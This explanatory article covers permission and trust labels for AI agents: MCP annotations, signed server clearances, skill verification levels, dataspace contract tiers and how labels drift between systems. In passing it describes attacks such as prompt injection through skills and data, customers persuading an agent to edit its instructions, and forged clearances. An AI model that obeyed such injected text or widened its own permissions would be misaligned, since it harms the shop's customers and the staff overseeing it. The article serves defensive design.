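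MCP's maintainers call these values hints because a server can mark a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. When they reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with it otherwise. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by requiring clients to distrust hints by default but letting each client decide how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. MCP's page on tools still requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, and its C# reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, advises clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

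A careful client loses little by ignoring such hints, because every default is already the cautious value and a hint can only make the client less cautious. In practice, some clients apply the defaults less strictly, and an explicit `destructiveHint: true` may make them show a warning they would otherwise omit. A client can safely accept that hint from anyone, because a false one only causes an unnecessary prompt.

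Hints are more useful when the same company runs the server and the client. The shop could let its agent call the shop's read-only tools without asking, and require approval for destructive ones. It could also combine hints with other information, for example by blocking open-world tools in any session that has read private data. No single hint can describe the danger this rule addresses, because it depends on what else the agent can do in the session. An otherwise harmless email search tool can help an attacker steal data if the agent also reads strangers' messages and can send information out.

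Clients make little use of these possibilities. According to the blog post, they most commonly use annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation, and most clients treat installing a server as sufficient evidence of trust. No client lets users filter tools by their annotations. About 17% of users use the nearest equivalent, GitHub's read-only mode. Waghmare and Sufi's comparison suggested that even honest annotations can be unreliable.

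Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers propose that a new annotation should count as a contract, rather than a hint, if it is useful only when true. Contracts belong in the authorisation system or the program that runs the tools. By that test, a lock on the refund policy is a contract. An MCP interest group is considering whether to add annotations to tool results and whether annotations should change between calls. Its agenda includes SEP-1913, a draft on trust and sensitivity labels, but the group can only make recommendations.

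### A signed clearance for a server

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) adds vouching to MCP without changing any of its messages. Metere works for Enclawed, which distributes the resulting software, mcp-attested. Enclawed wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server, but a normal connection would have offered the model every tool the server listed, possibly including one that deletes every email.

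In this design, a server publishes a short signed document at a fixed web address. The document identifies the server and gives its clearance, meaning the most sensitive level of data it may handle. The agent's harness has a trust root, a list of public keys and the clearance levels that each key's owner may vouch for. Before the agent uses any tool, the harness makes these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

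1. The document describes an MCP server.
2. It names a signing key and carries a signature.
3. The key is in the trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The key's owner may vouch for the claimed level.
6. The signature matches the document's contents.
7. The claimed level is at least as high as the one the task requires.
8. If the document lists web hosts, the server is on one of them.

The fifth check would stop the intern who signs a label without the right to, because the harness rejects any level that the trust root doesn't let the signer approve. Enclawed's development version includes a community signer who can approve levels only up to "internal", the second of six, and a separate signer who can approve up to the fifth. A server can't raise its own level after signing, because the level is part of the signed text and any change makes the sixth check fail. The stricter of Enclawed's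 two editions also locks the trust root at startup, so a misled agent can't add an attacker's key to it.

The operator keeps a list of permitted tools for each server, so clearing a server does not authorise all its tools. The harness refuses any unlisted tool, such as a deletion tool, before sending anything over the network, even if the server advertises the tool or describes it as harmless.

Google publishes no clearance document for its Gmail server, so in the case that motivated the design, the harness skips the eight checks and relies on a signed extension on the operator's own machine, which names Google's server and the permitted tools. Metere acknowledges that public servers generally do not publish such documents yet. He hopes that MCP's maintainers will standardise the format, because a server's document is currently useful only to programs already set up to read it. In Enclawed's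 open edition, a failed check produces only a warning, and the operator's software can continue.

Metere tested the gate with a small language model, which produced 27,025 distinct disguised or altered tool names and 14,378 distinct forged documents. The gate refused them all. This was nearly guaranteed because the gate accepts only exact tool names and the model had no signing key. The test shows that the code follows the design, but it doesn't check whether signers vouch for the right servers. An earlier set of attacks was more informative. In those attacks, the program accepted a valid document copied from one host to another, so Metere added the eighth check.

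A clearance document also doesn't guarantee how a server will behave after the harness admits it. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time, so a tool that was read-only at admission could later delete files while the server's signed identity stayed the same. Metere leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitoring program.

### Verification levels for skills

A skill's instructions can influence everything an agent does, so a malicious skill works as a lasting prompt injection. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that a signature is not enough to trust one. It shows that somebody endorsed the skill, but not that the skill does only what its manifest (an attached description of its permissions) declares. He therefore adds a verification level to the manifest:

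| Level | What supports it | What happens when the agent requests an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | A person or preset policy decides each time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill | Actions listed in the manifest run without a prompt, but others may need a person's approval |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents that try to do damage | As above, and the harness stops the session if its log does not match the actual changes |
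| Formal | A machine-checked proof | As for tested |

Metere calls the formal level aspirational. He chose fixed levels over a numerical trust score because he worries that an agent could argue its way up a continuous scale.

People assign levels before a session begins, and nothing can raise one during the session. The harness rejects a skill if its signer lacks the authority to vouch for the claimed level. The agent also can't edit a loaded skill or its manifest without approval. The harness treats any attempt as an irreversible action and records the decision along with hashes of the text before and after. If a person approves the edit, it creates a new skill that somebody must verify again before the next session. Without these rules, an agent could load a verified skill and replace its contents, and the skill would keep its level.

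Suppose the shop's agent uses a verified skill for answering tickets, and a customer persuades it to add "the refund period is 45 days" to the skill. An employee in a hurry might approve the edit, but that approval would not make the new text verified. The skill would regain its level only after someone examined it.

Metere also expects vouching to reduce the number of approval prompts, which busy staff tend to approve without much scrutiny. Careful reviewers would examine each skill once, before anyone uses it. This moves the burden of noticing problems to the reviewers.

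For the "tested" level, the harness compares the changes to a set of files after a run with the log of approved actions. Every change must match an approved action on the same file, and every logged action must match a change. Metere checked this comparison in 27,000 simulated runs. It raised no false alarms and caught every fault he had planted, but he planted only the four kinds of fault that it detects by definition. The comparison doesn't check what an agent writes, so a skill with permission to edit the support guide could change 30 days to 45 and still pass.

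### Agents that draft their own rules

A person who approves a tier may not understand the effect of the change. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) study this problem in dataspaces, where companies share data under contracts that software enforces. Agents can draft those contracts as well as work under them, and Lee and Lee call this the authorship hazard. They propose that an agent should be subject to policy but never its author, meaning the person whose act makes a text binding. An agent may still write drafts.

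In their design, a draft needs a person's approval before it can be published. The approval works once, expires quickly and covers the exact text the person saw. This stops the agent from publishing its own rules, but the agent can still influence the person who approves them. An agent preparing a contract reads a company's data, where an attacker can hide an instruction even in a column name.

Their example is a certificate of origin, a trade document that shows where goods come from. Each field has one of three tiers, which work as secrecy labels:

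| Tier | Fields |
|---|---|
| F0, public facts about the shipment | Certificate number and date, country of origin, product code |
| F1, commercial figures | Declared value, quantity and gross weight |
| F2, names of the companies involved | Producer, exporter and consignee (who receives the goods) |

The example contract lets the buyer's main agent read F0 and F1 fields for customs clearance. Its subagents may read only F0, and the system must remove F2 fields before the data reaches any agent. If someone moves the consignee from F2 to F0, the contract's wording stays the same and the change looks to a reviewer like a corrected label. But the system no longer has to remove the consignee's name, and agents may now read it.

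To measure such effects, Lee and Lee wrote a program that decides whether the contract permits a request. They fixed the program, the requests and the method of generating edits before the run. The requests covered every combination of seven requesters, eight purposes and eight actions. Six of the actions also involve a choice among 1,025 selections of fields:

`7 × 8 × (2 + 6 × 1,025) = 344,512 requests`

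The program evaluated all these requests before and after each of 90 separate edits. Most edits changed the contract's text, for example by adding a permission or shortening a ban. Six changed only a tier, moving each of the three F2 fields to F1 or F0.

All six changed what agents could read. Moving one field from F2 to F0 admitted 80 requests that the program had denied, 64 from the main agent and 16 from a subagent. Moving it to F1 admitted the main agent's 64 but none from the subagent, which may read only F0. These 80 are a tiny share of the 344,512 total, which counts conceivable requests rather than real traffic, so the share doesn't indicate the likely harm.

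Lee and Lee then tested which edits an automatic checker would send for closer review. One version checks only changes to the contract's text, and another also flags every change of tier. They tried narrow and broad readings of the text rules. A narrow reading might flag the deletion of a ban but miss an edit that makes the ban cover fewer purposes.

| Edits | Text only, narrow rules | Text only, broad rules | Text and tiers, broad rules |
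|---|---|---|---|
| 6 that changed only a tier | Missed all 6 | Missed all 6 | Flagged all 6 |
| 69 that changed the text and had an effect | Missed 33 | Flagged all 69 | Flagged all 69 |
| 15 that changed the text without any effect | Flagged 2 | Flagged all 15 | Flagged all 15 |

The first row follows from how the checkers work, since a program that reads only the contract can't detect a change made elsewhere. The experiment shows that such a change has real consequences and measures their size in this example, but it doesn't show how often agents would propose one. Lee and Lee ran it on their own model of the contract rules rather than in a working dataspace, and they have not yet built the central register that their solution needs.

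Their checker also flags changes that tighten a tier, because a tier can appear in a ban as well as a permission. If a rule forbade sending F1 fields abroad, moving a field from F1 to F2 would lift the ban for that field, although F2 sounds stricter. This caution creates work for reviewers. In an earlier set of drafts, the checker flagged all 30 harmless changes that tightened a tier. In their simulations, a central review team needed one approver for every 20 to 138 participating companies, depending on how many drafts the companies submitted. Lee and Lee did not test whether reviewers would reject the dangerous changes.

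The same problem could arise in the shop if a central register listed its supplier prices as staff-only and the agent had permission to tidy the register. The agent could open the prices to customers by changing one entry to "public", without altering any rule. The Accountable Surface manifest, which bars AI systems from the file that sets their levels, would prevent the agent from making this change. An employee could still make the change at the agent's suggestion, so the shop would also need a careful reviewer.

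### Rules for changing a tier

A scheme should treat a change as raising authority if it permits something the gate previously refused, whether or not the tier's number or name changes. This includes changes to a field's class or a tier's definition. Someone other than the agent, with authority over the level in question, should approve the change. The approval should end when the approved content changes.

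*Authority Documents and Scoped Authority for Agent-Action Evidence* (Schrock, 2026) sets out such rules in detail. Like Vaughan's, it is an individual IETF draft, published in August. In Schrock's scheme, a company's registry signs a statement of one person's authority, for example that the chief financial officer may release payments of up to $50,000. A program that receives the statement must already have grounds to accept the registry's key, because a key that arrives with a claim carries no authority of its own. The statement shows that the officer may approve payments in general, so the program must separately check that the officer didn't request the payment being approved.

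The designs cover different parts of the problem:

| Design | Who may raise a tier | How authority is withdrawn | What expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP hints | The server | The server changes the hint | Nothing |
| mcp-attested | A signer, up to that signer's limit | No online revocation yet | Signing keys, but not clearance documents |
| Skill levels | A signer with authority for that level, between sessions | Not settled for skills already in use | Nothing, though any edit requires new verification |
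| Lee and Lee | A person who approves the exact draft, or two people if the checker flags it | By revoking the contract | Approvals and contracts |
| Schrock | A registry whose key the receiving program accepts | By a final revocation | Keys and individual grants |
| GitHub's integrity levels | Maintainers, although an agent can also add an approval label | Blocklists and refusal labels override approvals | No time limit in the published rules |

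Withdrawing authority should take effect quickly, but a gate that reuses old decisions can delay it. Lee and Lee measured the delay on a test version of widely used dataspace software. When the program checked the contract and its revocation status before every tool call, the first refusal came 34 milliseconds after the revocation. These checks added about 20 milliseconds to each call, or roughly a second to a plan of 50 steps. Reusing each answer for five seconds removed almost all of that added time, but the program then allowed 99 more requests after the revocation. A version that read the contract but not the separate revocation register was still allowing requests when the test ended at 30 seconds. A gate that reads a file's tier only when a session starts could likewise keep allowing edits long after finance has locked the file.

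Protection against raising a tier can make it harder to lower one. The locked list of signers in Metere's skill design stops an agent from adding an attacker's key, but it also prevents the operator from removing a stolen key while the harness is running. Metere thinks the harness should drop a skill at the next check after its signer loses authority, and lists this among the open problems.

Expiry dates help when nobody remembers to withdraw a permission, but they work only if the underlying information is current. In Schrock's example, a proof of someone's role is signed at noon but relies on a staff directory last updated at six in the morning, so it can't establish the person's role at noon. If the receiving program requires newer information, it must refuse the action.

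The effect of an expired tier should depend on whether it granted or restricted access. When an agent's permission to edit the support guide expires, the agent should lose that permission until someone renews it. When a lock on the refund policy passes its review date, the file should stay locked, because a missed review doesn't mean finance has agreed to let the agent edit it.

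## Can tiers stay the same across systems?

The online shop's agent might read tickets in a help-desk program, policies in a GitHub repository and staff messages in Microsoft Teams. If finance locks the refund policy in one of these systems, the lock helps in the others only if they can read it and interpret it the same way.

One solution is for every system to use the same vocabulary. *SMCP* (2026), a proposed secure version of MCP, requires every session, task, message and tool call to carry or point to one security context, which includes the sensitivity of the data. Alternatively, each system could keep its own tiers and translate them when data moves between systems.

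Translating *n* schemes directly into one another takes *n*(*n* − 1) one-way tables. Translating through a shared vocabulary takes 2*n*, because each scheme needs one table into the vocabulary and one out of it. For five schemes, a shared vocabulary reduces the number of tables from 20 to 10, but for two schemes it increases the number from 2 to 4. Translating through a shared vocabulary also loses any local distinction that the vocabulary has no word for.

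### How tiers drift apart

Copying is the most common cause. Codex reads AGENTS.md, Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and GitHub Copilot reads a file in the `.github` folder. Suppose the shop writes "quote 30 days" in all three. If finance later changes the period to 45 days and an engineer updates only two of the files, customers get different answers from different agents.

A label can also disappear when someone converts or pastes the text. An employee who copies the refund paragraph into a chat message leaves `status: locked` behind in the frontmatter, and a program that converts the file to a web page may drop the field. The version history that Sulpovar and colleagues keep doesn't help, because a copy pasted into Teams is outside their vault.

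Labels can go out of date even when nobody moves the file. Livepeer requires a `lastVerified` date on its hand-written guides, but its policy sets no maximum age for that date. A program can calculate that someone last checked a page 200 days ago, but not whether it should stop trusting the page. The `stale_after` field in Wu's document store sets such a limit.

Two systems can also use the same word for different permissions. GitHub gives a stranger's ticket the integrity level `none`, and a workflow with a minimum of `none` may read it. In Accountable Surface, `none` forbids even observing. If a program copied `none` from GitHub into an Accountable Surface manifest, the shop's agent could not open its customers' tickets. Copying it the other way would expose a closed file to any workflow with a minimum of `none`.

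A shared field name doesn't guarantee a shared effect either. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) compares what different programs do when a tool has MCP's `readOnlyHint`. Claude Code runs such tools in parallel, while Copilot in VS Code runs them without asking the user. A false hint could therefore cause two edits to collide in Claude Code, or let Copilot make an edit the user hasn't approved.

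### Livepeer's pointers

Livepeer tries to prevent drift between copies by not allowing copies. Its structure policy classes AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and the equivalent files for other coding tools as adapter files, which may only point to the governing document. If a rule appears only in an adapter file, someone has to write it into a document at T0 to T3 before it counts.

Under this rule, the shop's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md would point to the refund policy instead of stating the refund period. Finance could then make a single change, and every agent that follows the pointer would get the new period. An agent that ignored the pointer would have no figure to quote, which is usually better than having an old one.

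The policy also limits the length of adapter files, so that they have room for a pointer but not for a copy of the policy. A parity check would enforce these limits whenever someone changed an adapter file, but Livepeer still lists it as planned, so nothing automatic catches a copy that no longer matches the original.

The policy cites two locked decisions for the rule. One passage credits D-DG-01, and another, which adds the length limits, credits D-DG-11. Both citations were still there in July 2026. They don't conflict, and the later decision may extend the earlier one. But the policy doesn't specify whether D-DG-11 replaces D-DG-01, so a program that looked up only D-DG-01 could miss the limits.

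A more serious conflict involves Livepeer's *Agent Governance Framework*, which calls AGENTS.md the canonical source for rules all agents share, such as those on Git safety. The structure policy gives AGENTS.md no authority. Despite its title, the framework is in the `policies/` folder, so it is T1 like the structure policy, and their tiers don't determine which one takes precedence. D-DG-01, a T0 decision, should settle the conflict if its wording matches the policy that cites it.

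The framework also still contains a lot of duplicated rules. It lists AGENTS.md, the adapter files and the contributors' instructions as sources for the ban on using port 3000 for previews. Cursor and Augment, two other coding tools, each have their own file with a rule against deletions. Some of this copying may be sensible, because an agent that starts with only a pointer to "never delete files" may delete something before it reads the rule.

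### Two GitHub labels for one file

GitHub itself uses two vocabularies. Agentic Workflows uses the five integrity levels. GitHub's MCP server, which gives other agents access to GitHub, takes its labels from the software package *ifc* (2026). That package marks data as trusted or untrusted for integrity, and public or private for secrecy.

*Information-flow control*, a Microsoft post about adding FIDES-style labels to real products, describes the company's work with GitHub on the server's labels. The table compares this description with the package's documentation and GitHub Next's description of workflow levels.

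| Item | Agentic Workflows | *ifc* | Microsoft's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| File on the default branch, public repository | `merged`, the top level | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| File on the default branch, private repository | `merged` | Trusted | Trusted |
| Stranger's issue, public repository | `none` | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Issue, private repository | `approved` | Untrusted | Trusted |

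The first row matters most for the shop. Suppose it keeps the refund policy in a public repository, finance merges the change to 45 days, and the agent reads the policy to correct the support guide. The workflow levels give the policy the highest integrity, but *ifc* labels it untrusted, so a gate like the one in FIDES would refuse the correction under *ifc*.

Both labels are defensible. The reason given in the *ifc* documentation is that any outsider can get text into a public repository through a pull request. GitHub Next reasons that a maintainer has vetted whatever is on the default branch. A maintainer who accepts a spelling correction could overlook a hostile line in it. But if merging never makes text trusted, nothing in a public project's files can ever count as trusted, however carefully its maintainers review them.

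The last row may only reflect a change between versions of the server, which would be another way for labels to drift. The *ifc* package's vocabulary did change. In version 1.0.4, published on 11 May 2026, `public` was the only named value for secrecy. Version 1.0.5 added `private` a week later. A program written for the older version would not recognize `private`, and if it treated unknown values as harmless, it would handle private data as public.

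### SEP-1913

The MCP community has a proposal for a shared vocabulary, SEP-1913, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*. A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is a design document for a change to the protocol. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote SEP-1913 to fill gaps their companies had found while running MCP. Morrow summarizes it in a related proposal, *SEP-1862*, under his account name, SamMorrowDrums (2025).

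MCP's existing hints describe tools. SEP-1913 would also describe data, by attaching annotations to the results that tools return and to later requests that pass the data on. In a mixed result, such as a list of search hits, each item could have its own annotations. Dumbris gives the rules for combining them during a session:

| Field | What it describes | Rule for combining |
|---|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | How sensitive the data is: low, medium or high | Keep the highest value so far |
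| `privateHint` | Whether the data is private | True if any value is true |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether outside parties are involved | True if any value is true |
| `maliciousActivityHint` | Whether there are signs of malicious activity | True if any value is true |
| `attribution` | Where the data came from | Add every source to the list |

Suppose the shop's agent reads a ticket with medium sensitivity, marked private and open-world, and then a support guide with low sensitivity, marked private only. The session's annotations become:

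`sensitivity = max(medium, low) = medium`

`private = true or true = true`

`open world = true or false = true`

`attribution = {help desk} ∪ {staff repository}`

A client could then refuse to post anything from this session on a public page. The rule for yes-or-no fields lets a single `true` mark the whole session, which works because `true` is the cautious value in each field. The rule would be dangerous for a field in which `true` meant "trustworthy", because one trusted file would make the customer's ticket trusted too. Such a field would need to be `true` only if every value is `true`. In March 2026, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog listed four other open proposals alongside SEP-1913, including one for a `trustedHint`.

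As with MCP's existing hints, a dishonest server could label a stranger's text as harmless. The proposal also has no field for who may edit what. A gate could use `openWorldHint` as a reason to refuse an edit to the refund policy, as FIDES does with untrusted text, but the shop would have to write that rule itself.

SEP-1913 is not part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The charter for MCP's Tool Annotations Interest Group listed it as a draft in April 2026, and the group's page on the MCP site still did in July. At the end of November, the MCP index did not list it, and every proposal there was accepted or final.

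Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* now require a working group or the core maintainers to sponsor a proposal. An interest group can only help frame the proposal or start a working group. The proposal also needs a working prototype and the votes of more than half of the core maintainers. Before it can become final, its sponsor must confirm that each requirement affecting how programs behave has a test or a documented reason for not having one. Such tests could show that two clients combine `privateHint` in the same way, which is an advantage over labels that each company interprets alone. They would not show that a server had applied the hint to the right data.

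### No field for permission to edit

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a resource is a file or other data that a server offers to clients. In the November 2025 version of the specification, a server can annotate a resource with its intended audience, its priority and the date of its last change. A later draft has the same fields. None of them records who may edit the resource, and no accepted or final proposal in the index has a title that suggests such a field. The interest group's charter leaves annotations on resources to separate work.

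MCP therefore appears to have no standard way to express "the finance team may change this file, but agents may not". The server that holds the refund policy can refuse an agent's edit to the original, so this gap matters more once another system has a copy. An agent could change the copy to 45 days without breaking any rule in the second system, and staff could then mistake the copy for the policy. It is therefore more important for the copy to include a pointer to the original than a list of who may edit the original.

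### Labels in a private field

Companies that don't want to wait for a standard can use `_meta`, a field where MCP clients and servers attach extra information under names they choose. The blog post recommends this for labels that matter only to an organisation running both the server and the client. It also treats `_meta` as a place to test an idea before proposing it for everyone.

Microsoft uses the field to attach labels to a tool call under the name `com.github.ifc/labels`. One label covers the whole call, and parts of it can have separate labels where needed. In Microsoft's example, an agent sends a message to a Teams channel. The call as a whole is untrusted and public, but the message text is trusted and only two named people may read it. Before the message is sent, a policy checks whether every channel member is one of those two people. If not, the agent may still send the message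 if the context is trusted, and otherwise the client asks a person.

A client that doesn't support `com.github.ifc/labels` ignores it and processes the message as usual. Older programs therefore keep working, but they lose the protection without any error. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot supports the labels only experimentally, with policies for selected tools on GitHub's own server. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the prototype doesn't yet show that independent companies can agree on labels. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal.

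Even with a shared format, systems would still have to translate user identities. Microsoft's example lists readers by their Teams user IDs, which GitHub doesn't use. The *ifc* package sends only the word `private`, and the client looks up the readers on GitHub when data is about to leave. Either way, a system that receives the data has to know which accounts belong to the same person. If it cannot match any of them, it is safest to assume that nobody there may read the data.

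The designs also differ in how finely they label. SEP-1913 and Microsoft allow a separate label for each item in a result. The *ifc* package gives a whole search result one label, the strictest that any item would need, because once the items are in the agent's context, the model can copy them together into anything it writes. A public search hit returned with a private one is therefore no longer safe to publish automatically. Separate labels help only if the harness keeps the items apart, as FIDES does when it hides them in variables.

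### Translating GitHub's levels into permissions

Suppose the shop's agent reads from GitHub, where items have integrity levels, and edits files in a repository that uses the Accountable Surface levels. It would be an easy mistake to match the two scales from the top down, which would turn `merged`, GitHub's highest level, into a high level of authority. The refund policy is a merged file, so the agent would gain the most power over the file that the shop most wants to protect.

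The mistake comes from treating both ladders as measures of the same thing. GitHub's levels rate the text that an agent reads, while the Accountable Surface levels limit what an agent may do to a file. A sound translation has to ask how much the agent may do after reading a given text. GitHub's advice that workflows should change code only if they read nothing below `approved` supplies most of the answer:

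| Lowest level the agent has read | Cap on its authority |
|---|---|
| `merged` | `local_edit` |
| `approved` | `local_edit` |
| `unapproved` | `advisory` |
| `none` | `advisory` |
| `blocked` | Not needed, because the gateway withholds the text |

The gate then intersects the cap with the file's level, just as the Accountable Surface scheme intersects several roles on one file. If the support guide is at `local_edit` and the agent has read the customer's ticket, only `observe` and `propose` remain, so the agent may suggest the 45-day figure but not write it. If the agent has read only finance's merged change, it may correct the guide. It still may not edit the refund policy, which is at `advisory`, no matter how trustworthy its source is.

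This translation loses several distinctions. `merged` and `approved` both become `local_edit`, so a change that finance has merged and a remark by one colleague have the same effect. `unapproved` and `none` also become the same. No GitHub level translates to `local_command` or anything higher, because knowing who wrote a text doesn't settle whether an agent that read it may run programs or use stored passwords.

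Translating back loses more information. A manifest lists the review required to change a file, but not the review its current text received. An `advisory` file could contain finance's approved terms or an error from years ago, so a cautious GitHub guard would have to label it `none`. Text that started as `merged` would become `local_edit` on the way out and `none` on the way back. After enough transfers between systems, everything would have the lowest label, which is the label explosion that critics of information-flow control describe.

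The receiving system can avoid much of this loss by storing the original label and the name of its scheme beside the translated label. Translating back can then restore `merged` without guessing, as long as nobody has changed the text in the meantime. The system also has to decide whether to trust the label. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) examines data that passes from an MCP server to a remote agent over A2A, a protocol for delegating work between agents. It treats the server's annotations as true because the server is a trusted local component, but that reason would not apply to a label from another company.

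### When the meaning is uncertain

If the receiving system can't tell which of several meanings a label has, it can limit the agent to the actions that every plausible meaning permits. For example, if a supplier's "advisory" label might mean {observe} or {observe, propose}, the agent may only observe. Whichever of these meanings the supplier intended, the agent does nothing that the supplier forbade.

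The drawback is that the gate will refuse some legitimate edits, but a wrong refusal is usually easier to fix than a wrong edit. When the gate wrongly refuses a correction to the support guide, the old text stays in place and someone can fix the translation table. A wrongly permitted edit might reach hundreds of customers before anyone corrects it. Refusals also do harm, since staff would keep quoting 30 days until the guide was corrected, so someone at the shop needs to read the log of refusals.

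The stricter value is sometimes the higher one. If a text's integrity is unknown, the stricter value is `none`. If a workflow's minimum integrity is missing, it is `merged`, because a higher minimum admits less. For a secrecy label, it is the shortest list of readers.

Precedence tiers have no stricter value. If the shop buys a competitor that also uses Livepeer's scheme, the combined company has two refund policies at T1, one of 30 days and one of 45. Choosing the shorter period would protect the company's money but might break a promise to the competitor's customers. Neither period is the cautious choice, so the agent should ask finance which policy applies.
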